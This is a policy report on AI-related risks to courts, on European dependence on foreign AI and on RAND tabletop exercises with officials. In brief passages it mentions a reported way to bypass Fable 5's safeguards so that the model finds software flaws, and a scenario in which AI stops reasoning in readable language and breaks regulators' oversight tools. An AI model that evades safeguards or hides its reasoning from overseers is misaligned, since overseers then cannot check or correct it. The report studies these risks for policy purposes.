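When borrowers default, as they do in Citrini's story, lenders go to court. Tenants go to court to get deposits back, and suppliers go to collect unpaid invoices. Scenario writers and judges have imagined four ways a legal system could stop settling such disputes: courts receive more filings than they can process, nobody can trust the evidence, machines take over the judging, or hackers steal, block or alter court records. Researchers have measured strain from extra filings, but no real court system has broken down because of AI.

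One set of scenarios for American courts came slightly too early to help with AI risks. The Just Horizons Council (2022), a group of judges, court managers and scholars, began with 13 forces that could change the courts, including cyberthreats but not AI. It arranged its scenarios in a two-by-two matrix, based on how well public services use data and how much social and political discord there is. The council published its report in December 2022, a month after the release of ChatGPT.

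### More filings than a court can process

Most legal problems never reach a court, largely because lawyers cost too much. Arbel (2025), in *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI*, considers what would happen if AI removed that barrier. In one of his examples, a family promised a New York housekeeper $600 a week but paid her only $300. She felt "stiffed" but didn't think of it as a breach of contract. AI could tell her that she has a claim and write it for her. But it would do the same for people with bad claims, so courts would get more of both. Arbel expects judges to respond by adjusting what he calls "legal thermostats", such as the standard of proof or the smallest harm that counts. The housekeeper could then afford to sue, but the law would protect her less.

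Suppose a court decides 1,000 cases a month and receives 950, so its backlog is slowly shrinking. If filings rise by 20%, it receives 1,140 and the backlog grows by 140 a month. After two years, 3,360 extra cases are waiting, which is more than three months' work. If each case also takes 10% more work, the court decides only 909 a month, and about 5,500 extra cases are waiting after two years.

*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found both kinds of pressure in American federal courts. For two decades, about 11% of civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases, involved someone without a lawyer. In the 2025 fiscal year the share was 16.8%, and the number of such cases was 41,490, nearly double the earlier average. Cases also produced more activity. By mid-2025, the court's log of motions, responses and orders averaged 23.3 entries in the first 180 days of a self-represented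 case, up from 16.9. For cases with lawyers, the average rose from 18.2 to 22.5.

Total federal civil filings were 14.4% above their pre-AI average. In the example, a rise of that size would add 87 cases a month to the backlog. The real courts haven't visibly slowed down. The share of self-represented cases that finish within 180 days has stayed in its pre-pandemic range. Judges may be working harder, or putting off other work that these figures don't cover.

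It is less clear how much of the rise AI caused. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* points instead to growing household debt and to federal agencies that stopped bringing many cases on people's behalf in 2025. Self-represented filings also rose by 42% between 2008 and 2012, long before ChatGPT. MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* reports that an official at the National Center for State Courts said nobody has yet proved a causal link. Shah and Levy don't claim to have proved one.

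The timing suggests that AI played some part. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) found that the share of plaintiffs without lawyers was almost flat before ChatGPT and then rose by about three percentage points a year. It rose sharply in civil rights cases and hardly at all in intellectual property, where a chatbot can do less of the work. But few poor people own patents, so financial hardship could also explain this difference.

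Software that detects AI writing can't settle the question. It flagged 18% of the complaints that Shah and Levy sampled from early 2026, including some written by lawyers. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that one detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same California complaints, depending on its settings. The Stanford researchers calibrated their method on filings that AI must have helped to write, because they contained invented citations. They estimated that more than a third of the 2026 complaints they examined in Santa Clara County showed signs of AI. AI drafting is therefore common and growing, but nobody knows how many of the people who used it would have sued anyway.

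By December 2025, courts around the world had written about 712 decisions on invented material, such as citations of cases that don't exist, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Some 90% of those decisions were from that year. The count leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed. Software can detect a non-existent case by searching a database, but it needs the full text of a decision to check whether a real case supports the argument, as Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* explains. If better AI models cite mostly real cases, the remaining errors will take judges longer to check.

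AI doesn't seem to help people win more often. In Cohen-Sasson's sample, 61.1% of complaints with signs of AI were dismissed, compared with 53.6% of the others. But some people do benefit. In December 2025 Amr Abouelmagd, who had no lawyer and used ChatGPT to help write his filings, won a round of a child-custody dispute at the US Supreme Court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Do-It-Yourself Lawsuits Aided by AI Are Clogging US Courts* (2026).

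### Evidence that nobody can trust

Judge Erica Yew of Santa Clara County has imagined someone using AI to forge a vehicle's ownership record, according to CivAI's *AI-Generated Evidence is a Threat to Public Trust in the Courts*. If a clerk accepted the forgery, anyone could later obtain an official copy of it, and judges rarely question official copies.

An informant in a federal case in Texas gave the government fake recordings that were convincing enough to lead to an indictment. The case later ended at the government's request, but the forgery first came up in open court at the informant's sentencing for obstructing justice. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) stresses that nobody has established whether AI made the recordings. OpenAI and Meta warned American rulemakers about deepfakes in October 2026, but few cases had been reported by then, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI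 Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). Daily Journal's *California's legal system is sleepwalking into an AI crisis* claims that people without lawyers routinely submit fake text messages and financial records in family and eviction cases. This claim is hard to check because few such cases lead to published decisions.

Courts would also fail if people could dismiss any genuine recording as a fake. In *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed*, Brown (2026) describes an Iowa case in which a woman recognised herself, her bedroom and a tattoo on the defendant's hand in a video of a sexual assault. Police never recovered the device that recorded it. The defendant's lawyer argued that AI could have produced the video but offered no evidence that it had, and the state's supreme court upheld the conviction. An Ontario court likewise rejected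 unsupported claims about police body-camera footage, according to Lee (2026) in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*. In both cases, judges wanted evidence that the footage had been tampered with.

American rulemakers have considered making this approach a formal rule. Under the 2025 draft of Rule 901(c), anyone who calls a recording an AI fake would first have to offer evidence of that. The other side would then have to show that the recording was more likely genuine than not. A separate proposal, Rule 707, covers evidence that a party openly presents as machine-generated, such as an AI reconstruction of a car crash. If offered without an expert witness, such evidence would have to meet the reliability standard for expert testimony. Ontario has draft rules on both AI-generated evidence and deepfakes (Wilbur, 2026, *Ontario to formalize civil procedure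 rules on AI-generated evidence*).

### Judgment handed to machines

The second of Clingendael's three scenarios for 2030 has AI judges in American federal criminal courts. The US government says they are fair, efficient and cheap. Leaked documents then show that the government, while calling the program neutral, deliberately chose a language model that makes rulings more racially biased.

Such a court would score well on speed and cost, and without the leak a defendant would struggle to prove the bias. An independent auditor could find it by giving the system the same case twice and changing only the defendant's race. Clingendael gives the scenario a single paragraph in a report about Dutch security and doesn't explain how the government got around the constitutional right to a jury. The scenario is therefore more useful as a warning about hidden bias than as an account of how courts might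 come to use AI judges.

Real courts use AI more modestly. *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026) reports that more than 60% of federal judges have used AI at least once, though for some that may mean a single search. Court professionals surveyed by Court Leader (2023) thought it unlikely that AI would replace human judgment within ten years.

Overwork could have a similar effect without any change in the law. Saxena reports that some state judges have more than 100 cases on some mornings, which leaves less than two and a half minutes per case in a four-hour morning. If AI drafts the orders, a judge has hardly any time to check them before signing. Stanford HAI notes that fake citations have already turned up in the work of judges as well as lawyers.

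### Attacks on court records

The published scenarios for this failure lack detail. Court Leader (2026) asked 287 court professionals to rate possible scenarios, and they thought it highly likely that cybersecurity would remain a major problem over the next ten years. That scenario mentions ransomware and data theft but doesn't describe how events would unfold, and it would come true in almost any future. *A Guide to Building Future Ready Courts*, from the National Center for State Courts, includes cyberattacks among the emergencies for which courts should have continuity plans.

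In August 2025, the US federal judiciary disclosed sophisticated and persistent attacks on its electronic filing system, which holds sealed documents as well as public ones. Some courts then moved sealed filings to paper. One anonymous source told Politico that the hackers had tampered with about a dozen case records in one district, but another source knew of no tampering.

In April 2025, the Legal Aid Agency, which pays for lawyers for people in England and Wales who can't afford them, discovered a cyberattack. Hackers took personal data about applicants going back more than a decade, in some cases including criminal records and financial details. The agency shut down its online services, and for months lawyers had to use stopgap arrangements to apply for funding and get paid.

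Neither institution said that the attackers had used AI. The breaches are good evidence that legal records are vulnerable, but not that AI has made them more vulnerable. Large-scale tampering remains hypothetical, but it could do more damage than theft, because a court that found 50 altered judgments among 100,000 would have to doubt all of them until it had compared them with a clean copy.

### Four remedies and their costs

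Courts could charge more for filing, tighten the rules for authenticating evidence, give clerks AI tools, or keep a paper system as a backup. None of these measures addresses all four failures, and most make it harder for some people to get justice.

| | Too many filings | Untrusted evidence | Machine judgment | Attacked records | Who may lose access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Higher filing fees** | Deter good and bad claims | No help | Ease the pressure to delegate | No help | People just too well off for a waiver |
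| **Authentication rules** | Add work | Help if aimed at real disputes | Don't test the machine's reasoning | Help expose altered copies | People who can't pay an expert |
| **AI help for clerks** | Strong if it saves enough time | Can pick out items to check | Makes it worse if judges stop checking | Adds a system to attack | People whose unusual cases it sorts wrongly |
| **Paper fallback** | Slows the court | Preserves some originals | No help | Keeps the court open | People who can't easily reach a courthouse |

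The court in the example would need 140 fewer filings a month, about one in eight of its 1,140, to stop its backlog growing. A fee would deter people with little money, whether or not they had a good case. Federal courts already charge $405, about twice the median fee in state courts, and the surge happened anyway.

It is fairer to restrict individuals who abuse the system. In November 2026, a Florida appeal court barred a disbarred lawyer from filing his own documents in his case after he had allegedly flooded the trial court with them (Hill, 2026, *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says*). Many were AI-generated. A month earlier, a British Columbia appeal judge, Susan Griffin, had warned that courts "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to such filings (Mach, 2026, *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*). The time judges spend on them delays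 other people's cases.

An authentication rule can't rely on a detector alone. Suppose parties submit 2,000 recordings, of which 20 are fake, and a detector catches 90% of the fakes but also flags 5% of the genuine recordings. It flags 18 fakes and 99 genuine recordings, so about 85% of the recordings it flags are genuine. Requiring an expert for every recording would be more reliable, but a tenant with a $2,000 claim can't pay an expert $3,000. The draft Rule 901(c) avoids that cost in most cases by requiring evidence of fakery first. But somebody facing a very good fake may need an expert just to get the court to look into it.

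The court could keep up with 1,140 filings a month if AI tools cut the average work per case by about 12%, but the existing backlog would remain. Daily Journal's *A flood at the courthouse door* recommends using AI to sort cases, find duplicate filings and draft routine orders that a judge corrects and signs. This would work only if the judge kept enough of the saved time to read the drafts. Requiring litigants to label AI-written filings would probably help less. In Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026), the legal journalist Joe Patrice expects such labels to become useless because AI will soon be part of nearly all the software that lawyers use.

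Switching to paper works best in a court that isn't already overloaded. Suppose an attack forces a court that can normally handle 1,000 cases a month to use paper for a month, halving its output. If it receives 950 filings a month, it falls 450 cases behind and needs nine months to catch up, using its normal spare capacity of 50 cases a month. If it receives 1,140, it falls 640 behind and never catches up, because filings exceed even its normal capacity. A planner who tested the paper system only at the old caseload of 950 would miss this.

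### Contracts, lending and public trust

Moderate court delays would have little effect on the price of loans. Suppose a lender is trying to recover $100,000 and pays 6% a year for its own funds. Each month of waiting costs $500, so the 3.4-month backlog in the example costs about $1,700. If one borrower in 50 ends up in court, the lender can cover this by charging every borrower $34 more. A four-year wait would cost $480 per borrower, and some lenders would stop lending to people who looked risky. On these invented figures, the strain measured so far seems much too small to cause a credit crisis.

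Legal costs are a more immediate problem for businesses. *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain* (Lee, 2026) reports that mortgage companies face a wave of lawsuits from people without lawyers, with invented citations and arguments that courts have already rejected. Employment lawsuits by people without lawyers rose by 49% in 2025, according to a law firm cited in *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026), though the number of lawsuits alone doesn't show how many were unjustified. The insurer Nippon Life says it spent $300,000 defending itself against one woman's AI-assisted filings. It is suing OpenAI, which says the case has no merit, Futurism reports. Businesses will pass some of these costs on to customers.

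Contracts would first become unreliable where one side can't wait for a court judgment. A small supplier that is owed $20,000 and has to pay wages on Friday might accept $14,000 today if a judgment is a year away. A customer who knows this has a reason not to pay in full. Large companies can demand payment in advance or write private arbitration into their contracts, but consumers and small firms seldom can.

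Americans are already wary of AI in court. A National Center for State Courts survey found concern that AI would harm the courts, according to CivAI, and Michigan News Source reports that people don't much trust it with courtroom decisions. But people who dislike AI judges may still obey human ones. It would be stronger evidence of failing trust in the courts if more people ignored judgments against them, or gave up good claims because they no longer expected a fair hearing.

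## A country that depends on foreign AI

Suppose the overloaded court in the previous section used an American company's AI tools to keep up with its cases. If the company withdrew them, the backlog would grow again. A country that also uses foreign AI in its hospitals, tax offices and ports could lose all of it on the same day.

The Dutch think tank Clingendael covered the danger of depending on foreign AI in its November 2025 study of AI and national security. It wrote the study for the Dutch intelligence service AIVD and the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure, and looked three to five years ahead.

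### Three stories from four quadrants

At a workshop in May 2025 (a footnote dates it to 8 April), people from think tanks, the Dutch government and the AI industry discussed a two-by-two matrix. One axis was whether the Netherlands and the rest of the EU have access to the newest AI, and the other was how widespread AI becomes. Clingendael turned three of the quadrants into stories and dropped the fourth, in which AI changes less and Europe has little access to it, because it was closest to the situation in 2025. Like the British health department's choice of futures, this selection may miss policies that fail when little changes, such as paying for computing centres that nobody needs.

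In the first story, freely downloadable models give terrorists and activists abilities that only states used to have. AI-guided drones that evade jamming hit five container ships in the port of Rotterdam, and the police don't know who sent them.

In the second scenario, AI agents are everywhere and many countries compete. Google's parent company tries to buy rAIdar, a fictional Dutch firm whose radar software is useful to both carmakers and the army, but the government blocks the sale. Dutch hospitals automate triage and halve the average wait for a first diagnosis. The AI judges also appear in this scenario.

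### Three days without power

The third story begins in late 2025, when President Trump tells the EU to give up Chinese technology, drop most of its rules on ethical AI and import less from China, or lose access to American AI products. The EU gives in. American AI then takes over many office jobs, and the profits leave Europe. When some politicians propose special taxes on AI and social media, Trump threatens to leave NATO.

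On 4 July 2029, a new version of ChatGPT upgrades Tesla's humanoid robots to look after children. Demand for electricity jumps, and power grids fail in the Netherlands and several other countries. On the same day, China imposes new conditions on Russia, which depends on Chinese AI. Huawei and other companies send "security updates" that give Beijing control of Russia's automated industries. When some regions resist, their power grids and logistics networks stop working until they obey.

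By the third day of the Dutch blackout in Clingendael's scenario, people barter because electronic payments don't work, and a gadget lover called Sytse is rather enjoying himself as he relearns how to plan a route. Clingendael doesn't describe that day at a hospital or a waterworks, where the consequences would be much worse.

The Dutch blackout would have happened even without dependence on American AI, because European-made robots would have used just as much electricity. The United States only threatens to cut Europe off, and the deliberate shutdown happens to Russia. A more useful test for Dutch officials would move the shutdown to Rotterdam, where the port's cranes stop after an update and the foreign supplier's government demands that the Netherlands drop a planned tax. Officials would then have to decide who may reject an update and work out how many ships the port can unload without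 the software.

The story also shows a problem with the matrix. It belongs to the quadrant without access to the newest AI, yet Dutch families have AI robots minding their children. They have access to the AI but lack control over it, and a government can have either one without the other.

### What the recommendations owe to the stories

Clingendael makes seven recommendations. Most of them rest on evidence that was available before anyone wrote a story.

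| Recommendation | Support in the stories | Other support | Likely without a story? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **License drones and humanoid robots** | The Rotterdam attack | Drone incidents at European airports and in Colombia in 2025 | Possibly |
| **Audit updates for machines that move** | China's control of Russian robots | Road and food safety checks | Probably not |
| **Protect public debate from manipulation** | Deepfakes before the 2029 European elections | EU law and a Dutch policy of 2024 | Yes |
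| **Keep biased AI out of public services** | The AI judges | The Dutch childcare benefits scandal | Yes |
| **Give people a right to human service** | Little | Self-service supermarkets and closing bank branches | Yes |
| **Invest in computing and strong Dutch industries** | Europe's dependence in the third story | EU investment plans and higher research spending elsewhere | Yes |
| **Appoint a digital minister** | None | Similar posts in Japan and the United States | Yes |

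The audit of updates is the most useful result of the exercise because it responds to a specific step in the story. It would catch hidden controls, but it wouldn't help if a supplier openly stopped its service. It could also delay urgent security fixes. If an audit takes two weeks, attackers have two more weeks to exploit a flaw that the supplier has already fixed.

Clingendael calls investment in Europe's own industries the best defence in all three scenarios. The Netherlands spent 2.23% of its GDP on research and development in 2023, so reaching the recommended 3% would require about a third more spending. That might reduce dependence on American AI, though Clingendael doesn't estimate by how much, and it would do little to stop the drones in Rotterdam.

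No recommendation covers how hospitals or payments would keep working during a blackout, even though the third story ends with one. The right to human service might incidentally help, because a bank that has to keep its counters open also keeps staff who can serve people without an app.

### The capability question that Clingendael left out

Clingendael extended current trends in "narrow" AI and left out AI that matches people at most tasks. Neither axis of its matrix measures how capable AI becomes. In 2025 this kept a long-running dispute among experts out of a practical workshop. By June 2026 the omission had become a drawback, because the US government had cut foreigners off from two frontier models over fears about what one of them could do.

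Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass the safeguards of its model Fable 5. The technique got the model to find flaws in software. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too.

In Clingendael's stories, governments use access to AI to win concessions or control. None withholds a model because it thinks foreigners having it would be too dangerous. A government that wants a tax dropped may settle for a smaller tax, but one worried about a model's dangers will want proof that the safeguards work. To provide it, the Netherlands would need its own experts who can test frontier models and show how Dutch users secure them.

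Relying on a second-rate substitute also does more harm as AI becomes more capable. A year-old model is good enough for drafting letters, but if attackers use the newest AI to find flaws in a hospital's software, a defender with last year's model may miss those flaws.

### Europe 2031

One day before the American order, on 11 June 2026, a group of AI researchers, think-tank staff and investors published a scenario that puts capability at the centre. Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues (2026), in *Europe 2031*, tell the story of Caroline Dubois, a French official at the European Commission, and Christian Vogt, a German who runs an AI company in California. It is 18,000 words long, according to Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*. The story starts in January 2025 with real events and continues to March 2031. The turning points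 still to come, as listed in Europe 2031's *Summary* (2026), are:

- **2027:** A freely downloadable model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos sets off a wave of ransomware. The United States and China respond by banning open frontier models.
- **2028:** AI stops reasoning in language that people can read, which breaks the tools regulators use to oversee it. Washington makes the Netherlands stop ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, from selling its older machines to China.
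- **2029:** Computing power runs short, and the United States rations frontier AI by country. Most of Europe has its supply from American cloud companies halved. The EU considers trade retaliation, but too few member states vote for it.
- **2030:** The leading American AI company buys struggling European carmakers and turns their plants into robot factories.
- **2031:** The White House demands direct control of ASML. Europe can become an American protectorate, side with China or decline alone.

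Europe 2031 (2026) describes its story as plausible but not a prediction. The group behind it took no money from the AI industry, and most contributors worked in their free time. But some of them have invested in European AI companies, which could gain from the huge public and private investment the group recommends.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* measures computing capacity by the electric power that AI data centres can use. In 2025 the United States had 17.3 gigawatts and Europe 1.4. The paper forecasts about 370 gigawatts worldwide in 2031, up from 30 at the start of 2026. Europe's share rises from about 5% to 8% in 2028, then falls back to just over 5%, or 21 gigawatts, in 2031. Europe's capacity would therefore grow about tenfold from the 2 gigawatts expected at the end of 2026, but its share would be roughly the same as at the start. In a more hopeful ending, its share reaches 15%,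 which would be about 56 gigawatts.

The group acknowledges that companies may never build some of the data centres they have announced. AI World, which tracks European projects, notes that the ten largest account for more than half of the planned capacity, so a few cancellations could noticeably reduce the total. More fundamentally, the forecast counts data centres located in Europe, while the argument for leverage depends on who owns them. In the 2029 episode, American companies can halve Europe's supply because they own it.

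The Parliament Magazine's *Europe’s doomsday AI scenario comes alive* points out that the American order did in 2026 what the scenario had forecast for 2029. The scenario correctly predicted that Washington would be able and willing to do this, but it attributed the move to a shortage of computing power, which had nothing to do with the actual order. The real restriction lasted less than three weeks.

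The recommendations also depend on four assumptions all being true: AI transforms the economy within years, second-best models won't do, Europe can't catch up cheaply, and owning data centres gives it bargaining power. If each had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be 41%. That may still justify a large investment, but it is a reason to prefer measures that are useful even if one of the assumptions is false.

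### Four ways to lose access

**Sanctions and export controls** are decisions by the supplier's government. The US government's order of 12 June barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even those living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). A set of American organisations regained Mythos 5 after the government approved this on 26 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that the controls had ended (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026), and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

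This was a mild test, because Anthropic's older models kept working throughout. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that such controls can also cover internal tools and AI agents that pass requests to a restricted model automatically. An organisation might discover that it depends on a restricted model only when one of those tools stops working.

Sanctions can also target one person. In February 2025 the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. Court staff later said that Microsoft had cancelled his email account and that he had moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft replied that it had never suspended its services to the court, though it acknowledged the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. The two sides still disagree about who was responsible for the disconnection. Microsoft sells both email and AI to European governments.

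**A price rise** leaves the service running for anyone who can pay. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic said that subscribers on most plans could use it for up to half of their weekly limit until 7 July, and would need usage credits after that. This changed what subscribers got for their money, but it was not an attempt to put pressure on a country. There is no well-documented case of a supplier using AI prices for that purpose. The danger grows as customers lose alternatives. If a tax office pays €2 million a year for AI, and doing the work by hand would cost €12 million, the supplier could raise its price almost sixfold before the office would be better off without it.

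**An outage** can block access without anyone deciding to cut it off. A recent Google Cloud failure in London interrupted Revolut's payments, and in April 2025 a power failure left most of Spain and Portugal without electricity for hours. Outages tend to be shorter than political disputes because suppliers, like their customers, normally want service restored quickly.

A supplier can decide to withhold a new model from customers. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview in April 2026, and later gave Mythos 5 only to chosen partners for defensive work. According to Europe 2031, the coalition that used Mythos for defence initially left Europe out. European banks and hospitals kept the services they were already using, but had to wait while others repaired their own software. In the Centre for Future Generations' "silicon blackmail" ending, companies go further and withdraw services that Europe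 already uses.

### Four policies against four cut-offs

| | Sanctions or export controls | Price rise | Outage | Supplier's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **European computing centres** | Useful only with a model that Europe may run | Help if they have spare capacity | Help if they use separate systems | Little help, except as leverage |
| **Second supplier** | Fails if one government can stop both | Strong | Strong if the two share no cloud provider | Strong, unless both withhold the same abilities |
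| **Open-weight models** | Strong once downloaded | Strong, as users pay only for computing | Strong if they run locally | Old copies work, but new versions may not come |
| **Manual fallback** | Slow but reliable | Very expensive | Good for urgent work | Slow, and too weak for cyber defence |

Europe could build its own computing centres and still lack an AI model to run on them. The June order covered foreigners wherever they were, so a data centre in Groningen would have lost access to Fable 5 too. The think tank interface argues that the EU's plans for huge AI computing centres also overlook demand. It suggests either signing up a few very large customers in advance or designing the centres for many small ones. AI World expects most computing equipment from 2026 to be outdated for training large models by 2031. That matters less for a reserve, which only has to run existing models.

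A second supplier is most useful for limiting prices. If a competitor offers the tax office the same service for €3 million, the current supplier can't charge much more. A second supplier also protects well against independent failures. If each of two suppliers is down one day in 100, both are down only one day in 10,000. But an American order covering all frontier models would stop two American suppliers at once. In June a second American supplier would have been enough, because the order covered only Anthropic's two newest models.

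No government can switch off an open-weight (freely downloadable) model that is already on a Dutch computer, but the best open-weight models are Chinese. When Anthropic tested the technique that had worried the US government, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws as Fable 5. For that kind of task, a downloaded model would have been a good substitute during the June cut-off.

Clingendael warns that models from adversaries may contain hidden weaknesses and biases. A hospital could reduce the risk by running the model on computers without an internet connection, though the model could still give bad advice. Using Chinese AI every day might also provoke the cut-off it is meant to guard against, since such use triggers Trump's ultimatum in the third story. Keeping a tested copy switched off until an emergency is less provocative, but somebody has to replace it as better models appear.

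Manual work is the only fallback that needs no computing power, and it depends on people who still know how to do the job. A benefits office that handles 10,000 claims a day with AI might have 200 trained staff who can each process ten a day by hand, or 2,000 in total. A three-day outage would leave 24,000 claims waiting, and a cut-off as long as the one in June, which covered 12 working days, would leave 96,000. If the AI could process 1,000 extra claims a day once it returned, clearing the larger backlog would take 96 working days. The office should therefore decide in advance which claims are urgent. If no more than 2,000 a day are, staff can process those first so that nobody has to go without food or rent.

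### When self-sufficiency costs more than it protects

In its 2027 episode, *Europe 2031* argues against replacing foreign AI too early. Germany and France propose a law requiring European AI for critical public work, and some organisations switch in advance. Their defences are well behind the frontier when the ransomware arrives, so they are the ones that get locked out of their systems and pay the ransom. The conclusion depends on the story's assumption that European models are much worse at cyber defence.

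A hypothetical hospital would lose €40 million in a successful ransomware attack. The yearly chance of such an attack is 5% if the hospital uses a European model and 2% if it uses the best American model. However, the American model has a 10% chance each year of being cut off, which would cost the hospital €20 million without a fallback and €5 million with one.

| Average yearly loss, in € million | Ransomware | Cut-off | Total |
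|---|---|---|---|
| **European AI** | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| **American AI, no fallback** | 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| **American AI with a fallback** | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |

The hospital is better off with American AI if its fallback costs less than €0.7 million a year, and with the European model if it has no fallback. If the European model improved enough to lower the chance of an attack to 3%, the average loss from using it would fall to €1.2 million, and it would be the best choice even if the fallback were free. A law requiring European AI everywhere would therefore help some institutions and harm others, depending on how far behind the European models are at each task.

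Full self-sufficiency would also require making the chips. According to Hetzner (2022), ASML concluded that a self-sufficient European chip supply chain would be "virtually impossible" because modern factories also need machines from companies such as Tokyo Electron in Japan. Even the 15% share of world computing in *Europe 2031*'s hopeful ending would take about 35 gigawatts more than the group otherwise expects. At an assumed €40 billion per gigawatt, that would cost €1.4 trillion, seven times the EU's €200 billion AI fund. The group considers most of that fund repackaged money or hoped-for private investment. American companies might pay for part of the extra capacity, but they would then own that part.

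Juijn and his co-authors therefore want Europe to be indispensable instead of self-sufficient. They recommend data centres built with American partners under European law, with guaranteed access to frontier AI, and a coalition with countries such as Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea. Each supplies something that AI companies need, so together they could demand access in return. But a guarantee from an American company would not bind the American government, so Europe would still need to have something Washington wanted.

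ASML is the strongest example of such leverage, but Europe could easily lose it. In *Europe 2031*, the Netherlands gives in on exports in 2028 because other EU countries offer little support, and it gets nothing in return. In Clingendael's third story, ASML is about to leave the Netherlands. A threat to withhold ASML's machines would be credible only if other European governments had agreed beforehand to share the cost of American retaliation.

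## RAND's tabletop exercises with senior officials

RAND, the American research institute where Herman Kahn began devising scenarios of nuclear war, puts officials through simulated crises to find out which agreements, powers and information are missing. Governments rarely reach such agreements before a crisis forces them to. In July 2026, RAND published the results of three sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. It has also run a much larger series on the arrival of human-level AI.

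### The "Day After" method

RAND's researchers devised the method for nuclear crises. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) describes exercises for the US Air Force on the spread of nuclear weapons after the Cold War. Each exercise had three steps, and after each step a group of 6 to 12 people wrote a memo to an imaginary president. On "The Day Of", the nuclear balance changed, for example because a hostile country threatened its neighbours with a new bomb. On "The Day After", somebody had used a nuclear weapon. The group then went back months or years to "The Day Before" and considered what the United States could do now to prevent such a crisis or limit the damage. This last step resembles the backcasting that the British government recommends, but starts from a disaster instead of a future that officials want.

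The researchers had considered and rejected four other methods. A review of published work would have covered only the few officials who publish, and interviews would have taken too long. They had no random sample for a questionnaire, so its percentages would have looked more precise than they were. With an opposing team, each game could have developed differently, and they couldn't have compared the groups' answers.

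A fixed script solves that problem, but the bomb still goes off whatever a group decides on the Day Of. The method can therefore show what people would want to do, but not whether it would have worked.

The exercises had 239 participants, 39 of them from RAND. Millot and colleagues claimed to have found the main schools of thought in Washington, but didn't claim that their findings had any statistical weight. They also told the Air Force, perhaps correctly, that air power was "uniquely suited" to the missions the exercises pointed to, but the Air Force had paid for the study.

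RAND first used the method for a cyber crisis in 1995. In *Strategic Information Warfare*, Molander, Riddile and Wilson (1996) describe an exercise they ran six times, about a conflict with Iran in which attackers could also reach computer networks inside the United States. Their first recommendation was to decide who in the government was in charge and put that person in the president's own office. Participants almost always became more worried as the exercise went on, and so did the researchers. The exercise can't show whether they were learning about a real danger or were frightened by the story.

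### FlowGPT, a model the state had paid for

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports on the three European sessions. RAND Europe ran them with the UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the British government, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In each country, fifteen to twenty senior officials played members of the Cabinet. In the scenario, their government had publicly backed and funded the developer of FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model that criminals were now using for large-scale cyberattacks.

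The officials first had to decide whether they were facing a national crisis or a problem the cybersecurity agency could handle as part of its normal work. Nobody had agreed on a threshold in advance, so they spent time debating the question instead of responding.

A threshold could be a simple weekly count. An agency that records ten serious attacks in an average week might call the Cabinet together when the count reaches 15, or when it reaches 20. If the attacks are independent, chance alone would produce a week with at least 15 about four times a year, but a week with at least 20 only about once in six years. If a new AI model doubled the average to 20, about half of all weeks would reach the higher threshold, so the Cabinet would probably meet within a fortnight. These numbers are invented, and real attacks come in clusters, so an agency would have to set its threshold from its own records.

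The officials also had to decide how to treat FlowGPT's developer. Acting against it meant damaging a strategic asset and admitting that the government had failed to supervise a company it had promoted. They had no reliable way to test the model themselves, so they depended on a voluntary risk assessment by the developer, which had the most to lose.

In the second turn, a competitor released an open-weight model with the same abilities and few safeguards. Until then, the Cabinet could have threatened the developer's funding or asked it to block the criminals' accounts. But a developer can't block criminals who run a model on their own computers. Something close to this has since happened with Kimi K2.7, the downloadable Chinese model that matched Fable 5 in Anthropic's test.

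Participants weighed whether to share intelligence about the attacks only with a few trusted allies or much more widely, even with potential adversaries. Sharing it widely would warn more of the likely victims but make it harder to keep secret. Proposals for protecting critical infrastructure included restricting access to the model and simulating attacks on important systems to find their weak points.

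Shamir and colleagues summarize the three sessions together, reporting what officials debated and wanted but not what each Cabinet finally decided or how the countries differed. One would expect the countries to differ most on the state-backed developer, because French officials have a real company to consider, Mistral, while the Netherlands has no AI developer of that size.

The officials' priorities became RAND's six main lessons. RAND doesn't rank them, but the change between the turns allows a rough test of each.

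| Priority | Problem in the exercise | Against misuse of FlowGPT | Against the open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agreed crisis thresholds** | Officials debated whether this was a crisis | Help | Help if they count attacks, whichever model the attackers used |
| **Reviews of cyberdefences** | Nobody knew which systems were most exposed | Help | Help |
| **Independent experts on AI risks** | The government relied on the developer's account | Help if the developer gives them access | Help, and they can simply download the model |
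| **Practical warnings for those most at risk** | Broad warnings and silence were less useful | Help | Help |
| **International agreements that start quickly** | Negotiations were too slow | Help | Help with defence, but can't recall downloaded copies |
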